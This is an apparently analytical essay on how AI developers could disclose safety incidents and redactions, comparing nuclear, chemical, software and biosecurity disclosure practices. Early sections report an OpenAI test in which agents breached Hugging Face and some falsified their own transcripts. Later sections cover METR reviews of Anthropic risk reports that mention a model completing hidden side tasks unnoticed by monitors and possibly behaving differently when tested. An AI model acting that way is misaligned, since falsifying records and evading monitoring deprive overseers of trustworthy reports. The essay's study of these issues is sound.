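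Readers learn little about the role of OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the Preparedness Framework, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board had the opportunity to review the investigation and repairs through its usual governance process. Readers can tell from this who oversaw the response, but not whether the framework affected the decision to continue in June or the training pauses that followed the breach.

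Forlini points out that OpenAI omitted the prompt its researchers gave the agents, and that Hugging Face's account, published on July 29, was more technical and included lines of code. METR and Redwood Research partly filled this gap by reporting that the agents were instructed to use only one specified weakness in the target and warned that other approaches would fail. For someone studying OpenAI's decisions, this summary is probably enough, and the missing reasons for June 27 matter more than the missing code.

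### Who checked the account

Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days on site at OpenAI. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they describe reading messages the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They accepted no payment, though OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

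OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which its staff had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators complained that this sample was incomplete, so OpenAI invited them back and provided a much broader set. They then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check can help show whether a company has handed over a selective sample, and it doesn't require access to the company's whole archive.

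The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for the analysis. They found that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents under investigation, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. Its redactions covered some numbers and, as Redwood Research notes, details of how the main model was trained and used. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. This resembles the treatment of cockpit recordings, but OpenAI restricted the quotations to protect intellectual property, and it had the final say instead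 of the investigators. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

OpenAI was evidently willing to share some commercial details. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, from which a rival can learn roughly how large it was but not how OpenAI trained it.

The larger gap was that the agreed questions excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI describes it as one of the experts hired to assist its lawyers.

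Outsiders therefore checked the agents' actions much more thoroughly than the decisions of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. If true, this is strong evidence for the new system, but METR and Redwood Research had no mandate to test the claim.

METR acknowledges that its investigators worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This influenced some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. The FAA has a similar worry about discouraging pilots from reporting, so it reduces the penalty for people who report. The NTSB's authority comes from the law, so it doesn't need to soften an investigation to be invited back. METR depends on companies' consent, as would an embedded evaluator without legal powers.

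### Why hiding the company's name would not be enough

De-identification works in aviation because each report has so many possible sources. Suppose a published report contains four unrelated details, each true of half the other reports. Of the other 4,694 reports that airline and air-taxi pilots filed in February, about 293 would match all four (4,694 ÷ 16).

If one of the 12 AI companies with safety frameworks published an anonymous case with four such details, each of the other 11 would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four. The chance that none matched, leaving only the real source, would be (15/16)¹¹, or about 49%. With six companies instead of 12, it would be 72%. Real details are often more revealing, since a reader who knows that agents attacked an AI platform in July 2026 needs no other details to identify the source.

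De-identification can still protect employees, since readers may know that a case comes from OpenAI without knowing which employee advised against stopping a test. It could also protect companies when statistics combine several of them over a long period, such as how many continued a test after a serious alert. But those statistics would leave out most of the details that make a case informative.

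AI also lacks an established equivalent of NASA. Several laws now require developers to report incidents, but the reports go to governments that can also penalise them. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report, and the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which also enforces their obligations.

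SB 53 includes some of the protections used in aviation. It exempts incident reports from public-records requests and requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised, aggregated summaries each year from 2027. But it defines critical incidents narrowly, and most of the definition concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

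The Hugging Face breach shows that definition could be hard to apply. Some agents falsified parts of their own transcripts during a test meant to measure hacking, not deception. A company could still argue that small experiments with falsified records did not materially raise the risk of catastrophe. The June 27 decision to let the test continue would be even less likely to qualify, because nobody outside OpenAI had suffered visible harm by then.

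Public incident databases cover a wide range of events, but mostly ones that are already known. The OECD's incident monitor, for example, includes *AI Reconstructs and Leaks Protected Cockpit Audio from UPS Crash* (2026), an AI-generated summary of that incident. Such a database helps researchers find published cases, but an engineer with a private concern has no reason to trust it with their name.

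The aviation model has spread to other fields, and NASA runs a similar system for American railways. An AI version would need an organisation to receive reports that cannot punish developers, understands training and testing, and can securely store details that could help attackers. Employees would also need protection from their employers, which the FAA's waiver was not designed to provide. Even then, the organisation might have to wait months before publishing an account of an ignored alert, because colleagues could recognise the test and guess who had reported it.

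## How nuclear, chemical, biological and software safety limit who sees details, and when

Removing names protects the people in an account, but an attacker rarely needs names. Nuclear regulators, chemical safety officials, software researchers and biologists have more experience protecting technical details. Some restrict who can read the details, and others delay publishing them until they are less dangerous.

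### Nuclear plants: publish the result but not the weakness

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects commercial nuclear plants for reactor safety, radiation safety and safeguards, which include security. It publishes most safety findings, and its *Inspection Findings* gives a colour rating for the most significant ones from the previous four quarters.

For security inspections, however, the public can read the report's cover letter but not the details of any findings, according to the NRC's *Inspection Reports for Operating Power Reactors*. When it announced this arrangement, the NRC (2006) said the letter would state whether inspectors had found a deficiency and, if so, that the plant had promptly corrected it or taken steps to compensate. This lets neighbours learn that a particular plant had a security problem without learning how to exploit it.

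The NRC's public report to Congress on 2025 also gives national totals: 156 security inspections at commercial plants, 59 findings of very low security significance and two escalated enforcement actions. Security results also count towards each plant's overall assessment, according to TMIA's *NRC Completes Reintegration Of Security Into Reactor Oversight Process Assessments*, a repost of an agency notice. A plant can therefore face extra inspections because of a weakness that is never made public.

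The NRC changed its policy several times before it settled on this balance. Around 1999, the designers of the inspection system concluded that publishing brief security findings posed no undue risk, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2008), an advocacy group that monitors nuclear safety. The NRC (2004) reported that it took down its website and removed more than 1,000 documents after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The NRC's *Update on Web Site and ADAMS Review* (2001), an internal notice, acknowledged that people could still find emergency plans on paper or microfiche in many places, but the agency no longer wanted to make them easy to get.

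The NRC took three years to tell Congress what it had removed. Representative Edward Markey asked for a list in November 2001. The agency promised one in March 2002 but didn't send it until December 2004, after he had asked again. In that reply, the NRC (2004) called the delay inadvertent and listed 11 general categories, including documents containing the coordinates of facilities. By then, under the agency's own staff guidance, coordinates were safe to release because anyone could look them up.

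In September 2004, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped publishing security results but said it would keep informing state officials, local police and other federal agencies (NRC, 2004). On October 25, it also suspended public access to its online library, which held more than 700,000 documents according to RCFP's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Blocks Website Access to Records* (2004). The NRC was worried about a smaller set, mainly on research reactors and users of nuclear materials, but had no quick way to block only those. The National Transportation Safety Board had a similar problem with its cockpit recordings in 2026. The NRC reopened its library in stages, prioritizing documents needed for hearings.

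### The NRC's test for withholding a detail

The NRC's executive director for operations, Reyes (2004), in *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure*, proposed a new test for such decisions. Staff had previously withheld information if it would give a terrorist a "clear and significant benefit". Under the new test, they would withhold anything that an adversary could reasonably be expected to find useful, which is a much lower bar. They would consider:

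- what kinds of attack the information might help with
- how much harm the public could suffer
- whether guards and other security measures protect the plant even if the information gets out
- whether the information is already available elsewhere
- whether other people who hold the information will keep it private

The Commission approved the test that November and, in the same order, told staff to restore documents quickly (Vietti-Cook, 2004, *Staff Requirements*). The NRC's web page *Withholding of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Power Reactors*, last updated in January 2023, still refers staff and plant owners to the guidance and invites the public to question it.

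The test often divides a single subject into public and private parts, as these examples from Reyes's guidance illustrate.

| Subject | What the NRC releases | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Site layout | Rough drawings and anything visible from public places | Drawings of doorways, stairs and equipment inside buildings |
| Strength of a structure | Analysis of how it withstands wind | Analysis of how it fails in an explosion |
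| Inspection findings | Most findings outside security | Uncorrected weaknesses that an attacker could use |
| Safety equipment out of service | The information, once it no longer describes the plant's current condition | The same information while the equipment is still out of service |

The last example is the easiest for an AI company to copy. If its monitoring fails for a month, the company can publish the dates and the cause once engineers have repaired it. The company could also copy the cover letter by stating that testers found a weakness in its monitoring and that engineers had repaired it. But readers would have less reason to trust that statement than a nuclear plant's cover letter, which the plant does not write itself.

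Reyes warned that strict controls on engineering information could make plants less safe if staff shared less with each other. He also described withholding information as only a hurdle for attackers, and thought it could be better to strengthen a plant's security as if they already had the information.

### When withholding goes wrong

Under the same guidance, staff were to mark incoming documents on fire protection as nonpublic and review them only if someone asked, even though Reyes expected most to contain nothing sensitive. The online library did not even list their titles, so for almost a decade the public could not know what to ask for.

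In *Senseless Deprivation*, Lochbaum (2014) describes learning of the practice from an NRC manager. He requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and in October 2014 the agency released hundreds of them. He had found no redactions. Before the release, the owner of the Oconee plant in South Carolina had applied to change its fire-protection requirements, and the NRC had approved the change without the public seeing the application. Lochbaum was a critic of the agency, but Reyes's own text supports his main complaint. An AI company could avoid this problem by publishing a list of the records it withholds, with the date and general subject of each.

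A dispute over flooding at Oconee and other plants downstream from dams is harder to judge. Perkins, an NRC engineer who led a review of the danger in 2010, said managers pushed him to leave out information the agency would normally release. In HuffPost's *Flood Threat To Nuclear Plants Covered Up By Regulators, NRC Whistleblower Claims*, a spokesman answered that the NRC had coordinated the necessary redactions with other federal agencies. The NRC later told Lawrence Criscione, another of its engineers, that the information could help someone attack the dam above Oconee and endanger people living below it.

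Criscione responded to this kind of argument in an interview with HuffPost, saying that if the agency believed there was a security vulnerability, it had to address it, not just keep it from the public. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Despite Safety Assurances, Whistleblower Concerns About Flood Risks at Nuclear Power Plants* (2017) reported that an NRC investigation had found 19 plants that failed to protect against flooding.

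A description of how a dam could fail may well help an attacker, but secrecy also removes public pressure to protect the nuclear plant. Under its rule for out-of-service equipment, the NRC can withhold details until the plant's condition changes, so if nobody fixes a weakness, the agency can keep it secret forever.

### Software: set a date for the details

Software researchers have dealt with this problem by setting deadlines. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a security flaw reports it privately to the vendor (the company or project that maintains the software) and withholds the details while the vendor prepares a fix. Traditionally, the vendor decides when to publish. Researchers at Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, worked this way for more than a decade and found that many fixes took over six months and some never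 came.

Project Zero still reports flaws privately, but it now sets the date:

1. On day 0, it sends the vendor a full technical description.
2. If the vendor releases a fix within 90 days, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it.
3. If the vendor commits to a fix within 14 days of the deadline, Project Zero can grant the extra time, but it still publishes by day 120.
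4. Otherwise, it publishes on day 90 even if there is no fix.

Flaws that attackers are already using get a deadline of seven days.

Vendors usually meet Project Zero's 90-day deadline. Of 1,927 flaws since February 2015, when Project Zero introduced the 14-day extension, vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a fix. It also reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

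These results are encouraging, but Project Zero is assessing its own policy, and the vendors may have had other reasons to speed up. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without deadlines, so fixes for other flaws may have taken longer.

Publishing an unfixed flaw could also help attackers. Project Zero thinks the short-term effect is neutral, because its reports usually describe only one part of an attack and anyone able to build the rest could probably find another flaw. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster and further after full disclosure, which is a reason to doubt that view. Getting vendors to fix flaws sooner seems a better justification for the policy than the claim that publishing unfixed flaws is harmless.

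### Announcing that a flaw exists

On July 29, 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each flaw about a week after reporting it. The announcement includes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details that would materially help someone find the flaw (Willis, 2025). A chip maker may fix a flaw quickly, but phone owners remain exposed until the phone maker adds the fix to its own software. Willis wanted to shorten that delay by announcing the flaw early, so that the phone maker knows to ask about it.

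Willis admitted that the announcements could bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose software nobody else builds on. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) that he had mixed feelings about the trial.

The trial was still running in November 2026. On November 3, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 unfixed flaws still within the deadline, 33 of them reported to Apple. Another six had passed the deadline, five of them in Google's own Pixel phones and Android software. Project Zero had reported the oldest two on March 17, 231 days earlier. Outsiders can therefore see that Google is late in fixing its own products without needing to understand the flaws.

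The trial has been less successful at tracking when fixes reach users. Project Zero had closed 57 reports from 2026 but listed the date of the first protected device as unknown for 46 of them. About half of the entries in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* also lack this date, although the page records how long vendors took, which was at most 201 days.

Deadlines also work only if vendors have enough staff to meet them. By July 2026, Anthropic's Glasswing programme, which uses AI to find software flaws, had found 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity in more than 1,000 open-source projects. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that disclosures on this scale were overwhelming the software's maintainers. An earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) noted that more than 99% of the flaws had no fix when the programme's existence became public. If every flaw had a 90-day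 deadline, maintainers would probably miss many of the deadlines, and attackers would get the details before a fix was available.

An AI company could set deadlines for disclosing its own decisions. In the invented launch, tests revealed the cheaper classifier's weakness on day −3. By day 4, the company could announce that a framework rule had delayed a release, name the rule, and promise a full account by day 87, 90 days after the tests. It launched the repaired system on day 12, so it could publish the account as early as day 42, leaving 30 days for problems to emerge.

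Attackers would learn little from the announcement because customers never used the weaker system. But rivals could learn that a launch was close, so the company might have to leave out the product's name. The company would also be setting its own deadline, whereas Project Zero sets deadlines for others, so it could easily extend the deadline whenever the account became embarrassing. Project Zero lists its exceptions, which makes them harder to hide. It had made 10 exceptions in 2,103 cases, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two widespread flaws in computer processors. A company could keep a similar public list of the accounts it owes, including the late ones.

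### Chemical plants: let people read but not copy

Some details stay dangerous because nobody can fix the underlying problem. A plant that stores large amounts of a toxic chemical can never rule out a serious accident. American plants that handle such chemicals file risk management plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that include estimates of how an accident would affect people beyond the plant's boundary. These estimates help neighbours understand the danger, but they could also help an attacker choose a target.

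In 1999, Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which required rules on how the public could see the estimates. The government issued the rules in August 2000 and set up 55 reading rooms, according to the EPA. Visitors may read paper copies and take notes, but may not photocopy or remove anything. With photo identification, they can see estimates for up to 10 facilities a month anywhere in the country. They can also see estimates for facilities in the emergency-planning district where they live or work, and for others whose accidents could reach that district, according to an EPA fact sheet. The Department of Justice's *Chemical Hazard Information* lists a phone number for making appointments at the department's reading rooms.

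The monthly limit mainly prevents people from collecting estimates in bulk. A resident can read about every plant nearby, but one person would need 30 months to compare 300 plants around the country. Thirty people working together could do it in one month. The rules protect much less against someone interested in a single plant, who needs only one visit and good notes.

There seems to be no public count of visitors. The closest figure is an EPA estimate, reported in PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks to Renew Chemical Accident Data Reporting Rules*, that 385 respondents spend a total of 610 hours a year on the programme's requirements. The respondents include state and local agencies, so the figure does not measure visits. Even if all 385 visited once a year, each room would average seven visitors a year.

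According to a summary by the consultancy Primatech, the EPA considers reading rooms an unrealistic way for people to get risk management plans. It argues that communities with many facilities need to compare them and consider their combined risk, and should not have to ask each one for information. The EPA planned to publish the less sensitive parts of the plans every year. In another Primatech summary, however, the agency defends giving out chemical hazard information on request as an appropriate balance between public access and security, and keeps the accident estimates in the reading rooms.

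The restrictions remain in force. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Access*, in a version current to August 2026, still requires paper copies in at least 50 reading rooms. EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* also lists freedom-of-information requests, a public data tool and an address lookup. The lookup tells people whether a home or school might be in the area an accident could affect, which is many residents' main question, without giving them the plant's analysis.

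AI companies could use reading rooms for long documents that become more dangerous when someone can search and combine them. For example, researchers and journalists could read a year of decision records under supervision and take notes on how often a rule changed a plan. A reading room would not protect a short piece of dangerous information, such as a working jailbreak, because a reader could memorize it. And if visiting required a long journey and an appointment, the company could claim to be open while almost nobody read the records.

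An equivalent of the address system would help customers. When Anthropic discovered that its filters had been off on some contractor platforms, a customer could reasonably have wanted to know whether its own service had the same gap. An AI developer can answer each customer without publishing a list of every unprotected system.

### Biology: publish the conclusion but not the method

In late 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on how H5N1 bird flu could spread between mammals. It recommended that journals publish the conclusions but leave out methods and other details that could help someone repeat the work. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* calls this recommendation unprecedented. The researchers and journals did not have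 to follow it.

The government agreed with the board and began looking for a way to give the missing details to people who needed them. This was difficult because public-health workers in many countries could use the findings to watch for dangerous changes in the virus, and somebody had to decide who qualified and how to send the information securely. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, export controls in various countries could also have restricted publication, and the World Health Organization advised publishing both papers in full.

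NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, to consider the revised papers. This time it recommended publication. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that it did so because the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable someone to threaten public health, and because new evidence suggested that the findings could improve surveillance. The board also stressed that preparing for a pandemic depends on countries sharing information freely. It did not explain what the new evidence was.

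Six members still opposed full publication of one paper. One of them, Michael Osterholm, wrote that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript", because he knew of further results that would raise the same question. In April, the board was still seeking a way to share sensitive findings with a limited group, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

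The board reversed its advice after both the papers and the evidence had changed, so the original advice may have been right. But without a working system for restricted sharing, the board had to choose between withholding details from researchers who could use them and publishing them for everyone. Scientific American reports that the molecular biologist Richard Ebright considered the revised decision practical.

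Project Zero has also found restricted sharing difficult. It normally refuses to share unpublished flaws with affected outside organisations, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent rules about whom to include. It uses disclosure deadlines instead, but these would not have worked for the H5N1 papers because biologists cannot fix a virus the way a vendor fixes software.

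AI companies face an easier version of the problem when they test whether a model can help with biological weapons. Very few people need the test questions and answers, so a company can choose those people and agree on secure access before it runs the test. A jailbreak that works on many companies' models is closer to the H5N1 case, because defenders around the world could use the details and it would be hard to decide whom to trust with them.

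### Which method suits which problem

A company can combine these methods. It could announce within a week that it has delayed a launch, publish most of the account three months later, and show the dangerous test results only to selected experts.

| Method | What is hidden | From whom | For how long | Who decides | AI disclosure problem it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cover letters | Details of security findings | The public | Indefinitely | The NRC | Reporting that a security or monitoring test found a weakness |
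| Nuclear delayed release | Equipment failures and other current conditions | The public | Until conditions change | NRC staff | Explaining a safeguard failure after its repair |
| Chemical reading rooms | Estimates of accidents' effects outside the plant | Anyone who wants copies or a large collection | Indefinitely | Congress, the EPA and the Justice Department | Letting outsiders study long risk reports or many decision records |
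| Chemical address system | The analysis behind each answer | People who use the system | Indefinitely | The EPA | Telling a customer whether a failure affected its service |
| Software deadlines | Technical details of a flaw | Almost everyone except the finder and the vendor | Usually until 30 days after a fix, or 90 days if there is none | The finder | Publishing a jailbreak or monitoring flaw that engineers can repair |
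| Announcing a flaw's existence | Everything except the vendor, product and dates | The public | Until the deadline for details | The finder | Disclosing a delayed launch before the full account is ready |
| Redacted biology papers | Methods that others could repeat | Everyone except approved experts | No set end, though the board reversed its H5N1 advice within months | The board advises, and authors and journals choose unless the law restricts them | Reporting tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons |

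## Writing and redacting the public version

However a company releases an account, someone has to write the public text and decide what to take out. Anthropic, OpenAI and several governments have rules for this, and METR has checked how Anthropic applied its rules.

### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to keep redactions in its public risk reports to a minimum and gives four reasons for making them:

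- **Legal compliance**, which includes export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with other organisations
- **Intellectual property**, which includes technical details of models and training, trade secrets and "other confidential business information"
- **Public safety**, where someone could use the information to cause harm
- **Privacy**, where the information is about individuals

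Anthropic says its reasons "include but are not limited to" these four. Embarrassment isn't one of them, but a company could plausibly call an embarrassing fact confidential business information.

Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to disclose the existence of each redaction. It aims to give a reason for each but doesn't have to, and it warns that many of the reasons will be "very high-level". The July version also narrowed guaranteed access to the unredacted report from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees, because some information is sensitive enough to need tighter control as the company grows. This weakens a check on the public version, since Anthropic relies on employees who have read the unredacted report to object if the public version hides too much.

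The policy also considers a report "significantly redacted" if the redactions remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk, and someone with only the public version cannot meaningfully assess whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions. Redacting the only estimate behind a claim that risk is low would probably meet this definition, but redacting a training technique might not if the published test results support the conclusion without it.

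The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the Board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets the definition. If one of them does, and the report also covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the automated-research threshold), Anthropic must get an outside review. Anthropic determined in November that it had met the threshold, which should make this requirement relevant. But the determination rested partly on future models, so it isn't obvious which current models count as highly capable.

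### OpenAI's clause and the laws

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for deploying a model for each major deployment. If OpenAI shelves a model, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, this clause doesn't require a public explanation. OpenAI may redact or summarise results and safeguards where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so a later version may differ.

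California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and, with each new frontier model, a report. The report summarises the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps taken under the framework. The last item comes closest to requiring developers to disclose their process, but a company could probably satisfy it by listing safeguards without explaining what the framework had changed. The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

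New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The text that legislators passed in June 2025 let a developer publish its safety protocol with "appropriate redactions", but gave the state's attorney general access to almost all of it. It also required the developer to keep an unredacted copy until five years after it stopped deploying the model. Amendments in 2026 replaced much of that text with provisions modelled on California's, so summaries from 2025 are unreliable on what companies will have to do.

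The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce the underlying duties from August 2, 2026.

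| Rule | Grounds for withholding | What the company must explain to readers | Who receives or keeps the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Legal compliance (including contracts), intellectual property, public safety, privacy and possibly others | That each redaction exists, with a brief reason if possible | The Board, the Trust, at least 200 employees and any outside reviewers |
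| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Where necessary, such as for intellectual property or safety | Nothing specific | The clause doesn't say |
| California's SB 53 | Where necessary for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or compliance with the law | The nature of the redaction and the reason, as far as the grounds for secrecy allow | The developer keeps it for five years |
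| EU Code of Practice | Anything that would undermine safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | Nothing specific | The EU's AI Office receives it, except for anything national security law protects, and the developer keeps its documentation for at least 10 years |

California's rule is stricter than Anthropic's because it allows redactions only on listed grounds and only when they are necessary. Contracts aren't a listed ground, so a company that had promised a partner secrecy would need to show that the information was also a trade secret or fell under another ground. The EU code gives regulators the most information and the public perhaps the least, because a company that publishes a summary doesn't have to show where it left something out.

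California's redaction rule covers what a developer publishes to comply with the law, which may not include everything in a risk report written under Anthropic's voluntary policy. The state rules could also change. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden much state law.

### METR's review of five redactions

In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and asked it to comment on the redactions. METR published two reviews on March 12, one of the February 11 draft and one of a version revised on March 3. In the second, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR considered the scope of the redactions, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the redacted text affected any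 of METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic redacted five passages and marked each with a footnote. It gave intellectual property as the reason for four of them and public safety as the reason for the fifth. METR thought intellectual property was a broadly appropriate reason, but noted that one of the four passages contained none and was only commercially sensitive. METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security" as the reason for the fifth.

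Redaction labels affect what readers imagine is missing. Someone who sees "public safety" may picture instructions for a weapon, while someone who sees "operational security" may think of how the company protects itself. Anthropic's current policy counts confidential business information as intellectual property, so labeling the commercially sensitive passage "intellectual property" fits the policy but would mislead a reader who took the words literally.

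METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside, but didn't identify which. The hidden text didn't greatly influence METR's conclusions, and METR marked the places where it had some influence.

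This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic didn't use these redactions to hide a weak argument. METR had serious criticisms of the report but could explain them almost entirely using public material. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but objected that Anthropic had done too little to find out whether the model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

Readers learn little from a redaction mark alone. Anthropic argues in the report that Opus 4.6 makes too many mistakes, such as getting dates wrong and accidentally deleting files, to hide secret goals through a long series of tests. In a footnote to that passage, Anthropic says only that it redacted some content to protect intellectual property. A reader can't tell whether a phrase or a page is missing, or whether the missing text contains further evidence or a qualification. The passage is part of the report's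 case that the model couldn't hide its goals from Anthropic's assessment, and METR remained uncertain about that claim even after reading the redacted text.

Redactions mattered more in a pilot the year before, when Anthropic (2025) redacted parts of a similar report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The redactions covered how Anthropic filtered training data and trained its models, how the models differed between generations, and the progress of internal research. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found them small and justified on balance. METR also publicly confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in place, so that readers could trust that nothing else had been removed.

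But some of the hidden material was important to METR's assessment. Anthropic used it to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and to show how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this material. The final report said that Anthropic had given METR some details about the difference between Opus 4 and 4.1, and an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure that combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Readers could then tell what kind of evidence METR had relied on, though they still couldn't see the estimate itself.

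Anthropic slightly reworded its public-safety reason for redacting text in its later report on Mythos Preview. The earlier reports redacted text that would "directly" increase the risk of misuse, but the Mythos report left out "directly". The change could be stylistic, but it would also allow Anthropic to withhold more.

### Facts that never reach the draft

A redaction mark shows that someone removed words from a draft. It gives no sign of a fact that the writer left out from the start. METR notes that Anthropic sent it various pieces of information that weren't in the report on Opus 4.6, and that it did not assess whether leaving each of them out was appropriate. Some of them would have helped readers:

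- Anthropic gave no figure for the training tasks that its automated risk scoring had missed. METR put it at 4%, and added that people at Anthropic had done a basic review of those tasks and found them no more worrying than the rest.
- Anthropic reported how often Opus 4.6 completed a suspicious side task without a monitor noticing. It told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This slightly reassured METR about the model, but made it slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

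Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and left both details in, so it evidently didn't consider them too sensitive to publish. The writers may have thought them unimportant.

The report also omitted that five staff had changed their answers to a survey, which Anthropic had already disclosed in the model's system card. Anthropic based its judgement of the model's research ability mainly on this survey, in which none of 16 staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. According to the system card, three of them had originally said that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. A reader who saw only "0 of 16" would have had no reason to suspect that any answers had changed,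 and none of the four redaction grounds could explain the omission.

thezvi praised the August 2026 Risk Report for revealing alarming information that Anthropic could have kept to itself, but only on the assumption that the company wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". A company can partly answer this doubt by writing from a fixed list. If its decision records always have the same fields, it can publish an entry for each one, even if the entry is "withheld" or "not recorded". Readers would then notice if an account said nothing about the original plan or the rejected options.

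### When most of the evidence is hidden

METR's November 5, 2026 report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic was much more heavily redacted than the reports on sabotage. METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to a German version of METR's text in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (uncutnews.ch), METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

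Anthropic's redactions left some of METR's figures public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores on a combined measure of model ability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR also reported seeing no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress, but thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

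Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, accepting that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive, and that explaining what was driving the speedup could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

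The worry about helping other developers is reasonable, but it would justify hiding almost any evidence of rapid progress, and outside scrutiny is more necessary when progress is faster. Redacting for this reason also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive influenced a particular redaction.

METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. If Anthropic published a risk report with this much evidence hidden, it would probably have to call the report significantly redacted. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so that readers could at least see which parts of the argument they were taking on trust.

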